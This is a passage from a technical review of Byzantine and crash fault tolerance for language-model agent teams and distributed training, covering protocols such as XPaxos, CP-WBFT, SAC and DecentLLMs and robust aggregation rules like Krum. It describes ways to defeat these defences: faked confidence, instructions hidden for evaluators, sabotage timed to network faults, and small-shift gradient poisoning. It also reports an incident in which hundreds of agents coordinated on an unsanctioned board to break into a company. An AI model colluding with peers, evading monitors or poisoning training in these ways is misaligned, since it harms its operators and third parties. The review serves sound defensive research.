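| C lies and the link is slow | No guarantee | No guarantee | Safe, may stall |

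Liu and colleagues built the XPaxos protocol on this model. It copies each request to a group of only t + 1 active replicas, which all sign and store it, and replaces the group if a member or a link fails. With three reviewers, A and C might approve change 212 as the active pair. If C later denies having seen the change, the next pair can still learn of it from A, as long as A's messages arrive on time. If A is cut off at that moment, B receives only C's denial.

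In tests across Amazon data centres, XPaxos was almost as fast as a version of Paxos tuned for long distances. Liu and colleagues recommend it where Byzantine faults are accidental, and so largely independent of network faults, or where an attacker would struggle to disrupt machines and links at the same time.

One of their assumptions fits AI agents badly. They count slow processing as a network fault because, in their experience, a working machine's computing time never matters next to network delay. But an agent that calls a language model may take minutes. If its protocol messages have to wait for the model, an overloaded provider makes honest reviewers look partitioned, and a single lying reviewer is then enough to cause anarchy. Separating the protocol code from the model calls, as suggested for Prime, would work here too.

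### Agents that choose their fault

These savings depend on limits that the designer sets before a hostile agent chooses how to behave. Suppose UpRight runs with eight replicas, u = 3 and r = 1. If two replicas equivocate, the six honest ones can split into two groups of three. The equivocating replicas join both groups, so each group reaches the quorum of five and the system makes two opposite decisions. Two faults are within the total limit of three, but both are equivocations, and r = 1 allows only one fault of that kind. An ordinary Byzantine design with seven replicas would have survived. Its quorum is also five, so each group would need three honest replicas, and there are only five in total.

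The same can happen to Basilic with nine replicas and a threshold of six. Suppose its designer expected one Byzantine, one deceitful and two benign processes. If the Byzantine and deceitful processes stay silent along with the two benign ones, only five processes reply and the protocol stalls. If one of the supposedly benign processes instead equivocates along with the Byzantine and deceitful ones, the other six can split into two groups of three, and each group reaches the threshold by counting the three that equivocate. Four processes are faulty in both cases, which is the number the designer allowed for. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli let the adversary choose which processes belong to which class, but only at the start, and each process then keeps to its class.

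XFT is vulnerable to a saboteur that times its faults to coincide with network trouble. Suppose reviewer C malfunctions for one hour in every thousand, and so does the link between A and B. If the two are independent, they coincide for about one hour every 114 years. A saboteur in C's place that can tell when the link is slow need only wait for the next bad hour, which comes about every six weeks. XPaxos includes a mechanism designed to detect Byzantine faults before they can coincide with network trouble, but it cannot detect a replica that behaves correctly until the trouble begins.

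Past fault rates can therefore justify separate allowances for accidents but not for sabotage. Any agent that can send a verdict can send a false one, so every agent that an attacker might control must count toward r in UpRight or t in Basilic, even if it has only ever crashed. The allowances that need fewer replicas remain useful for the other agents. A payment service that sets u = 3 and r = 1 assumes that an attacker controls at most one replica and that accidents silence at most two more. An engineer can examine that assumption by asking who holds the keys, who runs the servers and what text each agent reads. Trusted counters are more dependable because, as long as their hardware is not compromised, they remove one of the saboteur's options regardless of its intent.

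### Whether any limit holds when all agents run one model

A limit on faults makes sense for causes that affect agents one at a time, such as a failed disk, a stolen key or an injected instruction that only one agent reads. But copies of one model share their weights, so whatever in those weights leads one copy to misbehave may lead the others to do the same in similar circumstances. For such causes, no limit f below the number of agents n has an obvious justification. Clement and colleagues conceded a similar problem in conventional software, where there may be no feasible way to tolerate a shared bug that lets an intruder control every replica.

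An incident in July 2026 illustrates how far a shared failure can spread, although the agents were not running a consensus protocol. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them (58%) had joined the attack. A Byzantine protocol with 1,200 replicas could tolerate at most 399 faulty ones, or 599 with trusted counters.

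In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) concludes from the incident that misbehaviour can be highly correlated even among agents that pursue no hidden goal elsewhere. Some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. He says such a failure can spread through messages between agents or through a trigger they all encounter in a shared environment, such as a common code repository. The agents would appear reliable in tests without the trigger, so a low f estimated from those tests could be badly wrong.

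The incident is weak evidence about how often this happens, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the evaluation and used models with reduced refusals. Anderson also notes that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, which would make them more susceptible than a random sample. He cites a study by Papadopoulos and others that found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to mitigate.

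Using several models makes a limit on Byzantine faults easier to defend. Suppose the designer assumes that all the agents running any one model may become Byzantine together, and divides the agents equally among k models. With g agents per model, n is kg and f is g, so the condition n > 3f becomes kg > 3g. The system therefore needs at least four models, however many agents it has. Even 1,200 agents on three models cannot survive the failure of one model, though twelve agents on four models can. Trusted counters reduce the minimum to three models, but the designer still has to assume that the models do not share a trigger and that one model's agents cannot persuade the others to join them. Limiting the agents' messages to signed votes, with no free text, would make the second assumption easier to believe.

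## Language-model agent systems claimed to withstand both

A design that tolerates Byzantine faults should also tolerate silence, because a Byzantine agent may stop answering. Several research groups have built such designs for teams of language-model agents. In most of them, the agents judge whether an answer is right, which classical replicas cannot do, and the system gives more influence to the answers they judge best.

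The experiments support a narrower claim. The five evaluations below simulated faulty agents that sent wrong content, but did not simulate silence or delay. Most of the attackers did not try to evade the defence. Designs from earlier sections leave similar gaps: *The Six Sigma Agent* counts wrong answers as crashes, Semantic Quorum Assurance is aimed mainly at mistaken approvals, and the social harness has no measurements yet.

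### CP-WBFT: votes weighted by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, make the boldest claim. They report that their system, CP-WBFT, stays accurate when six of its seven agents are malicious, whereas Berdoz and colleagues found that a single Byzantine agent made consensus collapse. CP-WBFT works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question.
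2. A probe gives the answer a confidence between 0 and 1. In one version, the agent states its own confidence. In the other, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is correct.
3. Each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbours and switches to a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident.
4. The system averages the confidence of the agents behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

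Under the last rule, one agent with a confidence of 0.95 overrides six that agree on another answer with a confidence of 0.90. A single honest agent can therefore prevail if it is the most confident.

The six "malicious" agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In the self-reported version, the honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini and the others ran GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the activation version, they ran Llama 3.1 and Llama 3 respectively, both with eight billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues chose the ten questions for each task because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. One task was school mathematics. The other tested whether agents recognise that a question is harmless even if it sounds dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo.

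| Network and source of confidence | Right collective answer, mathematics | Right collective answer, safety |
|---|---|---|
| All agents connected, self-reported | 90% | 30% |
| All agents connected, activations | 100% | 100% |
| Star with a faulty agent at the centre, self-reported | 90% | 20% |
| Star with a faulty agent at the centre, activations | 100% | 100% |

The mathematics scores obtained with self-reported confidence are less impressive than they look, because the malicious agents were often right. In the fully connected network, 70% of the agents' first answers were correct, so even if the one honest agent never erred, the six malicious agents were right at least 65% of the time. On the safety questions, self-reported confidence may have made the collective answers worse. In a pilot with the same models and questions but no confidence scores, fully connected agents reached the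 right collective answer in 80% of rounds, compared with 30% when confidence scores were used.

In the activation tests, the honest agent was right and the other six were wrong on every question. The six ran the same model with the same random seed and almost no randomness, so their answers were probably nearly identical. CP-WBFT averages confidence instead of counting supporters, so six copies have about as much influence as one. For each task, the system made only ten choices, each between two answers. A method with a true success rate of 80% would get all ten right about one time in nine.

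The collective answer could also be right while most agents were still wrong. In the star network with a faulty centre, the activation version always chose the right answer, but only two of the seven agents held it at the end. A trusted program must therefore collect the answers and confidences and announce the result.

### Why this does not contradict the one-third bound

Zheng and colleagues write that their agents often exceed the classical one-third limit. That limit applies to agreement on a value that no agent can verify alone. Suppose the payment service has received two versions of change 212, and its reviewers must agree on which one keeps the number. Either version is acceptable if all honest reviewers choose the same one. A reviewer cannot work out the choice from the code, so it has to rely on messages from the others, and dishonest reviewers can exploit that by lying.

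By contrast, one reviewer can settle whether change 212 charges customers twice by making a test payment, whatever the other reviewers claim. Similarly, an agent that can solve a mathematics problem can find the right answer however many other agents lie about it. Such a system is limited by how well its agents can check answers.

The headline case also makes agreement trivial, because a single honest agent has nobody to disagree with. It could satisfy both classical conditions by keeping its starting value and ignoring every message. With seven agents, the bound rules out a solution when three, four or five are Byzantine, because at least two honest agents then remain and could be led to different values. The weaker models in these tests never tried to cause such disagreement by sending different answers to different neighbours.

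### An attacker that claims to be certain

CP-WBFT's rules give a lot of power to an agent that lies about its confidence. Suppose six honest agents hold the right answer with a confidence of 0.9, and one attacker sends a wrong answer with a claimed confidence of 1.0. In a fully connected network, each honest agent sees a more confident neighbour and switches, so all seven support the wrong answer. An ordinary Byzantine protocol with seven replicas can tolerate two such attackers.

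Lee and colleagues ran this attack with an adversarial agent that sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. With one such agent among seven, the agents' average accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, fell from 61.9% to zero in the fully connected network. On an easier set of mathematics problems, it fell only from 52.7% to 42.3%. The smaller drop may be because CP-WBFT lets an agent switch only when a neighbour's confidence is strictly higher, so an honest agent that also claims 1.0 keeps its answer.

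This test appears to have used only self-reported confidence. Activations should be harder to fake if one trusted operator runs all the models and takes the readings itself, because an agent cannot just state a number, but an outsider who runs an agent can send a false reading. The classifier also makes mistakes. In separate tests, its best versions judged 84–85% of mathematics answers and 93–95% of safety answers correctly. Nobody has tested whether an attacker could find wrong answers that the classifier rates highly. The method also cannot be used with hosted models whose providers do not expose activations.

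### Scoring by the recipient

Lee and colleagues' own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), disregards whatever the sender claims about its confidence. Each recipient scores the answers itself. The designer sets F, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any reliable agent may have. Both faulty agents, which err while following the protocol, and adversarial ones count toward F. The protocol has five steps:

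1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each answer it receives. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently first and then compare.
4. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and either revises its answer or keeps it.

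The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, six in the experiments. By the paper's formula, seven agents then make 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a single vote.

The network must also have enough connections that discarding answers cannot break it into isolated parts. Lee and colleagues require it to be "(F + 1)-robust", which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Seven fully connected agents satisfy this for F = 3, as do some networks with fewer links.

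The filter also guarantees that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. If a Byzantine answer that scored lower than every reliable agent's answer survived, the F discarded answers would have scored no higher and so would also be Byzantine. The agent would then have F + 1 Byzantine neighbours, one more than the design allows. Lee and colleagues state this guarantee for every agent, but the argument works only for reliable ones, because a faulty agent that gives its own answer a very low score may discard nothing.

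Neither guarantee implies that the surviving answers are right or that the agents will agree. With F = 3, SAC allows three Byzantine agents out of seven. This is also more than one-third, and here too a capable agent can check the answers to the tasks.

In the main experiments, four agents ran a strong model, two ran a weak one and the seventh was adversarial. The last row of the table is for four strong agents and three adversarial ones. All results are for fully connected networks, and the majority is determined by a vote among all seven agents after the last round.

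| Test and strong model | Majority right, CP-WBFT | Majority right, SAC | Strong agents' accuracy before and after SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harder school problems, GPT-4o-mini | 43.0% | 80.0% | 81%, then 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 83%, then 82% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 74.4% | 68%, then 72% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 56.2% | 53%, then 56% |
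| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0% | 76.7% | 74%, then 67% |
| HMMT-25 competition problems, GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 93.3% | 100%, then 93% |

SAC does far better than CP-WBFT under this attack, but Lee and colleagues chose an attack aimed at CP-WBFT's weakness, which favours SAC. A majority vote on the agents' first answers, before any exchange, would have been a simpler baseline. On HMMT-25, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every question correctly at the start. Four is a majority of seven, so that vote would have scored 100% with seven model calls per question. SAC used many more calls and lowered the score to 93.3%. It was more useful on MATH-500, where the agents had something to learn from one another. The weak agents improved from 42% to 55% and the strong ones from 68% to 72%.

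The adversary tested against SAC sent answers to unrelated questions, which are easy to reject. An attacker who knew the protocol would send a plausible solution with one subtle error, or hide an instruction in the answer for the scoring model to award 1.0. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one attack, and warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

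SAC's published algorithm sets no deadline for neighbours to answer. With a deadline, silent agents should do limited harm. If three of seven agents fell silent, each of the other four would have three neighbours left and might discard all three answers. An agent that did so would keep its own answer, losing the benefit of the exchange but taking in no new errors.

### DecentLLMs: separate evaluators and no leader

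In DecentLLMs, the recipients also do the scoring, but they are a separate group of agents. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents it as an alternative to systems in which one leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. If the leader is Byzantine, the vote fails and the group has to start again with another leader. When each round requires slow model calls, several Byzantine leaders in a row cause a long delay. A mediocre proposal can also win the vote even though another agent has a better answer.

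DecentLLMs replaces the leader's proposal with a competition:

1. The user sends the question to a group of worker agents, which answer it independently.
2. Each worker sends its answer to every evaluator through a reliable broadcast, a protocol which ensures that honest evaluators all receive the same answer from a given worker even if that worker equivocates.
3. Each evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as contradicting known facts or departing from the question.
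4. The evaluators exchange their scores by the same kind of broadcast.
5. For each answer, every evaluator calculates the geometric median of the scores, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
6. The answer with the highest combined score wins, and each evaluator reports it to the user.

A simplified example shows why Jo and Park use a median. Suppose each evaluator gives a single total out of 100. The geometric median of single numbers is the ordinary median. Three of the five evaluators are honest, and the other two give zero to the good answer and full marks to the bad one:

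| Answer | Honest scores | Byzantine scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70, 72, 75 | 0, 0 | 43.4 | 70 |
| Bad | 20, 25, 30 | 100, 100 | 55 | 30 |

Taking the average selects the bad answer, but taking the median selects the good one. With an honest majority, the median of single numbers always lies within the range of the honest scores, but Byzantine evaluators can push it to either end of that range. Suppose the honest evaluators give one answer 60, 70 and 80 and a slightly worse one 55, 65 and 75. Two Byzantine scores of zero lower the first median to 60, and two of 100 raise the second to 75, so the worse answer wins. The method is therefore dependable only when honest evaluators roughly agree. Lee and colleagues similarly call DecentLLMs brittle when scores vary widely.

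Jo and Park require an honest majority among both workers and evaluators, which is a weaker requirement than two-thirds. This is possible because the agents sign their messages and the network is synchronous. (The formula in the paper is slightly stricter than a majority. With nine evaluators, it allows three Byzantine ones, although the geometric median itself can withstand four.)

The DecentLLMs threat model includes agents that do not respond, that send conflicting messages, and that collude, but the simulated attacks covered less. The simulations inserted advertisements into Byzantine workers' answers and changed numbers at random, while Byzantine evaluators gave full marks to those answers and zero to honest ones. Up to nine workers ran open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and the evaluators ran stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The questions came from MMLU-Pro,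 a multiple-choice benchmark. Jo and Park compared DecentLLMs with majority and two-thirds votes on a leader's answer, and report that DecentLLMs reached consensus faster and produced better answers.

The evaluators' collusion was a serious attack on the median, but the workers' attack was crude. A worker could instead hide an instruction to the evaluators in its answer. This could influence all of them at once, including the honest ones, and a median cannot correct for a majority misled in the same way.

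One silent worker could also make each request in a system like this take the full timeout, because evaluators have to wait that long for any worker that hasn't responded. Jo and Park say the timeout should be generous because models differ in speed. Late scores are worse than silence, because two evaluators that have received different sets of scores may choose different winners.

### How team structure affects the damage

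Most working agent teams have no voting protocol at all. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, measured how much one faulty member damages such a team. They introduced errors in two ways:

- AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions. A language model works out what the agent does, lists ways to introduce errors that other agents are unlikely to notice, and adds them to the agent's role.
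- AutoInject leaves the agent alone and alters its messages. By default, it changes 20% of the lines or sentences in every message.

Huang and colleagues tested six systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Only one agent was faulty at a time, and the others had no information about the fault. All tasks had scores from 0 to 100.

| Structure | How agents communicate | Systems | Average loss |
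|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent receives work from others that also talk to each other | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 points |
| Flat | All agents talk to one another | Camel, SPP | 10.5 points |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 points |

They attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of the answer. In MAD, for example, a judge hears two debaters, only one of which was faulty. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code that every later agent depended on. The benefit may therefore come from having a second answer to compare, and a hierarchical system without one might do no better than a linear one.

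The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the differences. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, but Self-collaboration (linear) and SPP (flat) did only programming. Faults caused the largest loss in programming, at 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 in mathematics and about five in each of the other two tasks.

Rewritten instructions lowered the teams' scores by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 points with GPT-4o. The drop was larger with GPT-4o because it was better at following the instruction to hide errors. In a few cases, errors improved the result. With GPT-3.5, MAD's score for evaluating texts rose by up to 12.1% when AutoInject altered messages.

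Huang and colleagues then added two checks. The Challenger changes every agent's instructions so that it can question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects messages between the others. In the best case, the two together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems, Self-collaboration and Camel. That would reduce a 20-point loss to about 0.7 points.

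The faulty agents did not adapt to these checks. Each check was modelled on one of the two ways of introducing errors and then tested against that kind of fault. The Inspector also has to be trustworthy. A compromised one could rewrite every message it handles, which is more power than any single faulty agent had in the original team.

### A veto for every validator

A team can give its checkers the power to stop the work. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, describe a language for setting out such rules in software development, and a program that enforces them:

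1. Several validators examine a task and each returns a pass, a warning or a blocker.
2. If enough of them pass it, the program issues a signed, single-use token. The threshold may be one validator, a majority, roughly two-thirds or all of them.
3. The agent cannot continue without a token.
4. If warnings prevent approval, the agent may try to repair the work a limited number of times.
5. If any validator returns a blocker, or the repairs fail, work stops until a person decides.

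No approval threshold overrides a blocker. Prifti and colleagues simulated five validators that were right 70% of the time, then replaced some with compromised ones that always gave the same verdict. When the compromised validators always approved and the rule required unanimity, the system approved less than 1% of bad work with two of them, 2.2% with three and 14.8% with four. These figures follow from multiplying the rates at which the remaining honest validators pass bad work. One does so 14.8% of the time, so two independent validators both do so 0.148 × 0.148, or 2.2%, of the time.

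When a single compromised validator always returned a blocker, the system rejected all good work at every threshold. The veto raises the effective quorum to all n validators, so any one of them can halt progress.

A plain vote without a veto treats the two attacks alike. Suppose a majority of five decides, and honest validators err independently.

| Accuracy of honest validators | Bad work approved if one validator always approves | Good work refused if one validator always rejects |
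|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| 95% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The veto is much better than a plain majority at stopping bad work when validators are weak. If validators are accurate and err independently, a plain majority withstands one compromised validator, whether it approves bad work or rejects good work, although earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that language models err independently.

Prifti and colleagues accept the risk of a halt because a halt is visible, whereas bad work that passes may reach customers before anyone notices. The program reports which validator blocked the work and the reason it gave, and a person can then overrule it. Accepting halts is reasonable for risky changes, but a halt does not show whether the validator is hostile. A hostile validator could block only security fixes, each time giving a plausible reason and taking up a person's attention.

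They suggest limiting new validators to warnings and watching for validators that block unusually often. They also suggest choosing a different threshold, but in their simulation a single blocking validator halted the work under all four thresholds. The severity scale has no level for a missing verdict, so the effect of a crashed validator would depend on the implementation.

Their test with real agents did not use the veto. On 191 software repairs, agents succeeded 50.3% of the time both with no guidance and with written instructions to keep changes small. When a program enforced the same instructions by having a validator check each change and send it back if necessary, they succeeded 67.0% of the time. The validator could not stop the work permanently. Prifti and colleagues explain that an automatic benchmark counts every halt as a failure, so it cannot show the value of stopping to involve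 a person.

### The tests compared

| System or study | Faults injected | Silence or delay | Did the attacker adapt to the defence? | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT, Zheng and colleagues | Weaker models answering normally | Not tested | No. Lee and colleagues later added an attacker that claims full confidence | Agents with fixed answers; the same agents before the exchange |
| SAC, Lee and colleagues | Weaker models; irrelevant answers with a claimed confidence of 1.0 | Not tested | To CP-WBFT, but not to SAC | CP-WBFT; the same agents before the exchange |
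| DecentLLMs, Jo and Park | Advertisements and altered numbers; evaluators giving full or zero marks | In the threat model, but not among the simulated faults | Partly. Evaluators colluded, but workers did not try to deceive honest evaluators | Majority and two-thirds votes on a leader's answer |
| Team structures, Huang and colleagues | Instructions rewritten to produce hidden errors; errors inserted into messages | Not tested | No. Faulty agents hid their errors from teammates, but did not respond to the added checks | The same teams without faults; a single agent |
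| Veto for validators, Prifti and colleagues | Simulated validators that always approve or always block | Not tested | No. Their verdicts were fixed | Four approval thresholds, with zero to five compromised validators |

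## Missing and corrupted updates in distributed training

Faults also affect AI systems during training. Training a large model takes more computation than one machine can provide, so developers divide the training examples among many machines, called workers. In each round, a server sends every worker the current model. Each worker calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the model's errors on that worker's examples. The server averages the gradients, uses the result to adjust the model, and starts the next round.

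Honest workers in distributed training compute gradients from different examples, so their gradients rarely match. The server therefore has to combine differing gradients rather than look for a quorum of matching replies. Replies could match if every worker repeated the same calculation, but Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that this would defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

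### One missing update and one false one

Suppose four workers send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one parameter. If a fifth worker sends nothing, the server can average the other four and get 1.0. If the fifth sends −50, the mean becomes (4 − 50) / 5 = −9.2, and the model moves a long way in the wrong direction.

An attacker who knows the other values can produce any mean it likes. To get −9.2, it multiplies that number by five and subtracts the honest total of 4.0, which gives −50. Blanchard and colleagues used this argument to prove that no weighted average with fixed, non-zero weights tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging removes most of the attacker's power:

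| What the fifth worker does | Mean | Mean without the highest and lowest values |
|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing, and the server averages the other four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sends nothing, and the server counts it as zero | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| Sends −50 | −9.2 | 0.97 |
| Sends 50 | 10.8 | 1.03 |

Blanchard and colleagues count a silent worker's update as zero, as in the second row. This makes the step smaller but keeps it in the right direction. If the highest and lowest values are dropped, the result stays between 0.97 and 1.03 whatever the fifth worker sends.

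### The trimmed mean and Krum

The rule in the last column is a trimmed mean. To tolerate f Byzantine workers among n, the server drops the f highest and f lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, so n must exceed 2f. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) found that part of the remaining error is proportional to the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. Adding workers does not reduce this part if the fraction stays the same, but giving each worker more examples does.

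Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole gradients instead of single parameters:

1. For each gradient, the server finds the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to them. The total is the gradient's score.
3. It uses the gradient with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each value has two neighbours. A worker that sent 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, while the one that sent −50 scores about 5,192, so Krum picks 1.0. The server must count only near neighbours. If it measured the distance to every gradient, one attacker could send an extreme value that pulled the overall mean away from the honest workers, and a second could send that mean and be selected.

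Krum's guarantee has two conditions. The first is n > 2f + 2, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that needs only n > 2f. The second limits how much honest gradients vary. By the formula in Blanchard and colleagues' paper, the typical random error in an honest gradient must be below 24% of the true gradient's length with one attacker among five workers, and below about 9% with five among 25. Workers can reduce the error by averaging over more examples, but the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best settings, so the condition becomes harder to meet late in training.

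### Small shifts that add up

These rules discard outlying values, so an attacker can succeed by sending false values that are well inside the normal spread. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the corrupt workers all sent the same slightly wrong values. Some honest workers' values were further from the mean, so the server could not reject the false values without also rejecting honest ones. With 20% of the workers corrupt, the attack cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%, despite the defences of the time, including Krum and the trimmed mean.

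The damage accumulates because the false values always shift the result in the same direction. Suppose attackers shift each round's result by 0.02, while noise from honest workers moves it by about 0.1 in random directions. Nobody could detect the shift in a single round. But over 10,000 rounds, the shifts would add up to 200 if nothing corrected them, while the noise would largely cancel, leaving a total of about 10.

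In a real run the honest gradients counteract the corrupted ones, so the model settles at a distance from its best settings. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that any aggregation rule that treats each round separately can leave such an error, however long training continues. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are all such rules.

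Their remedy has two parts. First, each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, instead of its latest gradient. If honest gradients vary by about 1.0, an average over 100 of them varies by only about 0.1, so a constant shift of 0.3 that was hidden by the variation in a single gradient becomes detectable. Second, the server applies centred clipping, which limits how far any worker can move the result from the previous round's result. With a previous result of 1.0 and a limit of 0.2, the worker that sends −50 counts as 0.8, and the mean is 0.96.

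Karimireddy and colleagues tested this defence on 25 workers, of which five were attackers, or eleven for one type of attack. Against the two attacks built on small shifts, accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers. The proof for centred clipping covers only up to 10% attackers, well below the shares tested. The defence also needs workers to keep the same identity, because no rule could reach the best settings if a different set of workers could turn Byzantine in every round.

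### Honest workers with unusual data

A defence that discards unusual gradients may also discard honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models to recognise handwritten digits, with no attackers. Each digit was half as common in the data as the one before, so the two most common digits made up 75% of the examples. Models trained with median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy, because the server kept choosing gradients for those two digits and ignored the other eight. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit.

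A fraud-detection model in the payment service could fail in the same way. If one region has a rare kind of fraud, its honest worker will send gradients unlike all the others. A server that evaluates gradients only by distance will have difficulty telling that worker from a malicious one, just as a reviewer has difficulty telling a delay caused by a saboteur from one caused by an overloaded machine.

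### When absences put attackers in the majority

In federated learning, devices such as phones train a model on their own data and send only updates to a server. The devices are often offline, and the server may ask only a few of them to take part in each round. Attackers can therefore control a much larger share of the devices in one round than of all devices.

Suppose five of 25 devices are Byzantine, and each device takes part in a given round with the same probability. The attackers outnumber the honest participants this often:

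| Probability that a device takes part | Rounds in which attackers outnumber honest devices |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 50% | About 1 in 2,200 |
| 10% | About 1 in 13 |

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) tested training with 25 devices, 20% of them Byzantine, and 10% participation per round. In this setup, there is a 98% chance that Byzantine participants outnumber honest ones in at least one of the first 50 rounds. Two standard training methods collapsed within the first pass through the data, even when robust aggregation replaced the plain average.

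In the proposed method, DeMoA, the server stores the latest momentum from every device. Each round, it applies a robust aggregation rule to all 25 stored values, whether or not each device took part, so attackers always account for five of the 25. Values from absent devices gradually lose weight. DeMoA reached the highest accuracy in most tests, but did poorly with some aggregation rules.

The proof covers far fewer attackers than the tests do. In a simplified example from Otsuka and colleagues, the guarantee at 10% participation holds only if fewer than about one device in 540 is Byzantine. They have not yet tested an attack designed to exploit the stored values.

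DeMoA's server picks the participants at random. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) explains that attackers do better if they can choose when to participate. If the five attackers join every round while the 20 honest devices each join 10% of the time, a typical round has five attackers and two honest devices. Attackers can also save their false updates for rounds with few other participants. Maric and Abbas present an analysis without experiments, and they stress that a round with more attackers than a rule can tolerate does not always damage the model.

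One recommendation is for the server to wait until enough devices have reported. With five possible attackers, Krum requires at least 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 devices. At 10% participation, a server would typically need about seven rounds to collect updates from that many devices, so the protection slows training considerably.

### Late workers and flooding

If the server waits for every worker, each round takes as long as the slowest machine needs. In asynchronous training, the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives. A late gradient is out of date because the worker calculated it from an older version of the model. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) shows that limiting the size of each gradient can keep a very slow worker from holding back training.

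A Byzantine worker also gains influence by sending updates faster. If one attacker among ten workers sends 20 updates while the others send one each, it supplies 20 of the 29 updates, or 69%. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) therefore assumes a limit on the share of Byzantine updates instead of the share of Byzantine workers. The share of Byzantine updates must be below one-half, which excludes the attack in this example.

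*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) presents Throttle, a method that works without it. With n workers, a worker's first update in a round has weight 1/n, and its later updates have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on. However many updates a worker sends in a round, their total weight stays below 1/n + 1/(q − 1). With ten workers and q = 11, the limit is 0.2, twice the weight of a single first update. A larger q restrains attackers more but wastes more work from fast honest machines. In the paper's experiments, Throttle was faster and more robust than competing methods, and it beat ordinary asynchronous training even without attackers.

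A crash could still stop the algorithm. A round ends, and the weights reset, only when every worker has reported. As written, the algorithm would let one crashed worker keep the round open indefinitely while the weights of the other workers' updates shrank towards zero. A deadline would prevent this but could exclude honest workers that are only slow.

Several groups now train language models on machines that volunteers connect over the internet. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics processors, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters while machines failed, joined and left. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters in a run that admitted untrusted participants. These runs show that large-scale training can survive constant departures. A successful run is weaker evidence that training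 can survive attacks, unless its organisers know how many participants attacked it and how. *Go With The Flow* (2025) presents a crash-tolerant training method and states that it does not cover Byzantine machines. The experiments with known attackers described above mostly used small image classifiers.

### Why a wrong result costs twice as much as a missing one

If the server controls the data, it can have machines do overlapping work and recover exact results instead of estimating them. The method comes from error-correcting codes, which add spare symbols to a message so that the recipient can repair damage. Recovering a missing symbol takes one spare symbol, but correcting a wrong symbol in an unknown position takes two.

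The reason is easiest to see with polynomials. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a quadratic curve, and d + 1 determine a polynomial of degree d. Suppose N machines each calculate one point on the same polynomial.

- If S machines are silent, N − S points remain. The server needs d + 1 of them, so N must be at least d + 1 + S.
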